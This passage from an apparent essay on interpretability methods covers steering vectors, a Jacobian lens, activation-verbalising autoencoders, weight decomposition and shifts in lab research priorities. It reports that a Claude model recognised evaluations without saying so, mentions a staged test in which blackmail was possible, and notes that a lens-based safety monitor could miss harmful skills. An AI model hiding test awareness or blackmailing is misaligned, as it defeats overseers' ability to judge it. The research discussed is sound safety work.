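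It is less clear whether dictionaries are the best source of steering vectors. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at both detecting concepts and steering in Gemma 2 models. Ordinary written instructions worked best for steering. A 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes that ranking. Neither result is strong evidence about whether networks have atoms, because a good steering vector can be a mixture of several features and a real atom can have little effect on its own.

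### Words a model has not written

The Jacobian lens requires no labelled examples, and it supplies a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They calculate how a small change to the activation vector at one layer and position would change the model's final vectors at that position and later ones. The grid of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. In a single text, it partly reflects what the model happens to be doing there, so they average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

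$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the change, and $t'$ is the position of its effect. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$, then applying the model's usual last step for scoring tokens, gives a ranked list of the words that such an activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

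Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, the answer became "6". On 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5.

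Some of these directions behave rather like symbols. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several processes can use the same representation. This is evidence of stable content, which classicists require. But in the full test, which covered 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked best, and number-word swaps worked poorly. The lens also gives an unordered list, so if it shows "threat", "executive" and "survival", a researcher still has to work out who is threatening whom.

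The words in the lens account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but this small part has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. The researchers built separate probes for unstated steps such as "spider" and split each probe into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they stopped it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. Anthropic reports that deleting the most active lens directions throughout a text reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero, but the model still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before.

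The lens is therefore a poor guide to skills that don't depend on these directions. Claude could continue a passage with lines of the right width even though no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens's numbers didn't change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A safety monitor that used only the lens could miss a harmful skill that the model used as automatically as it breaks lines.

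The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out noisy data and finds intermediate steps more reliably. This version still applies one linear formula per layer, so it could miss information stored non-linearly.

### Describing activations in sentences

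Other researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. Such training needs correct answers, but researchers usually don't know what an activation represents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this. They trained two models that both started as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the squared error:

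$$L = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbaliser}(\mathbf{h})) \rVert^2$$

The method resembles an SAE, but it encodes activations in ordinary prose instead of a sparse code. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language, such as Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began, and even before anything in the prompt suggested one. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. They did this without a list of the model's features, and the training data gave them independent evidence that the explanation was right.

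The method can also find representations that a model's written output doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to transcripts from 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. In ten evaluations, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. The researchers couldn't check these descriptions against the truth, but the rate of descriptions indicating recognition rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested.

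Individual descriptions are much less reliable. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage didn't mention. False claims were common throughout training, though general themes were more accurate than details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Because the verbaliser is itself a language model, it might infer things that the vector doesn't contain, and researchers can't see which part of the vector led to a given sentence. The method also requires a lot of computation. Training a verbaliser for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and each description takes about 500 tokens.

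### A sentence about a state

A sentence can accurately describe an activation that doesn't itself have the structure of a sentence. When a nurse looks at a thermometer and says "the patient has a fever", the nurse's sentence has a subject and a predicate, but the column of mercury does not.

Two of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results support treating their descriptions in the same way. Translating a description into French or shuffling its points barely harmed the reconstruction, so the reconstructor didn't depend on the original grammar. And the descriptions were readable only because the researchers had first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude. In some early runs without this training, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. None of this rules out structured activations, since a translation preserves who did what to whom. One could test for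 such structure by swapping the roles in a description, from "the user is deceiving the model" to "the model is deceiving the user". If the swap systematically changed the reconstructed vector, and the model then behaved accordingly, the vector would at least distinguish the roles.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues for explaining AI systems the way people explain one another, through propositional attitudes such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. Each consists of an attitude, such as belief or desire, and a proposition. Chalmers sets a challenge called thought logging, which is to record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

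A thought log could have shown whether Claude, in the staged test, was noticing that blackmail was possible or intending to commit it, because these are different attitudes to different propositions. The Jacobian lens shows neither attitudes nor propositions. A verbaliser can express both, but it sometimes reports ones the model doesn't have. The log would consist of sentences, but this doesn't imply that the network has a language of thought. On Dennett's view of belief, the log's entries can be true without the network containing a separate state for any of them. A classicist would expect such states to exist, with parts that match the parts of the proposition, and would need evidence from inside the network to show that they do.

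### Decomposing weights and training sparser networks

SAEs, probes and lenses all work on activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a version in January 2025 that splits a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. In a later version by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, each matrix of weights is a sum of simple pieces:

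$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes along another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. To find out which pieces matter for an input, the method randomly weakens those it predicts to be unnecessary and penalises any change in the network's output.

Because the pieces have to add up to the original weights, researchers can avoid the unexplained remainder that SAEs leave in activations. But even in a complete set, a piece might be as hard to label as Smith's loop counter. The original method needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical, and Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated theirs on networks only slightly larger. VPD, whose results Linsefors cites, is a more recent method of this kind.

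Another option is to train a network that is easier to analyze. Interference clutters the weights of ordinary models. Turner and colleagues note, for example, that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent such clutter by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections.

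One of their models learned to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another indicated whether the mark was single or double. An attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the string. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. These models show that a transformer can have interpretable parts when it is trained to have them, but they are weak evidence about the parts of a transformer trained in the usual way.

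### Why two laboratories changed their plans

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In March 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority after disappointing results. By December, Nanda and colleagues were calling their new approach "pragmatic interpretability", in which they choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks. They admit that in 2024 they judged SAEs mainly by how accurate and sparse their reconstructions were, without knowing what a somewhat lower error would make possible.

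Their reasons were the rapid progress of AI and the limited success of earlier methods. They thought near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach, though they couldn't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. In a podcast quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he did not expect researchers ever to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Smith, who had argued that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong, co-wrote the new plan. Still, the slow progress with SAEs could just as easily be due to a poor method as to a lack of atoms in the network. One reader objected that choosing research for its near-term impact steers people away from basic discoveries, whose uses are often impossible to foresee.

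On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team explained a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey's leading reasons are that misaligned behaviour already needs investigating, and that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. These reasons concern urgency and would apply even if every network were full of classical symbols.
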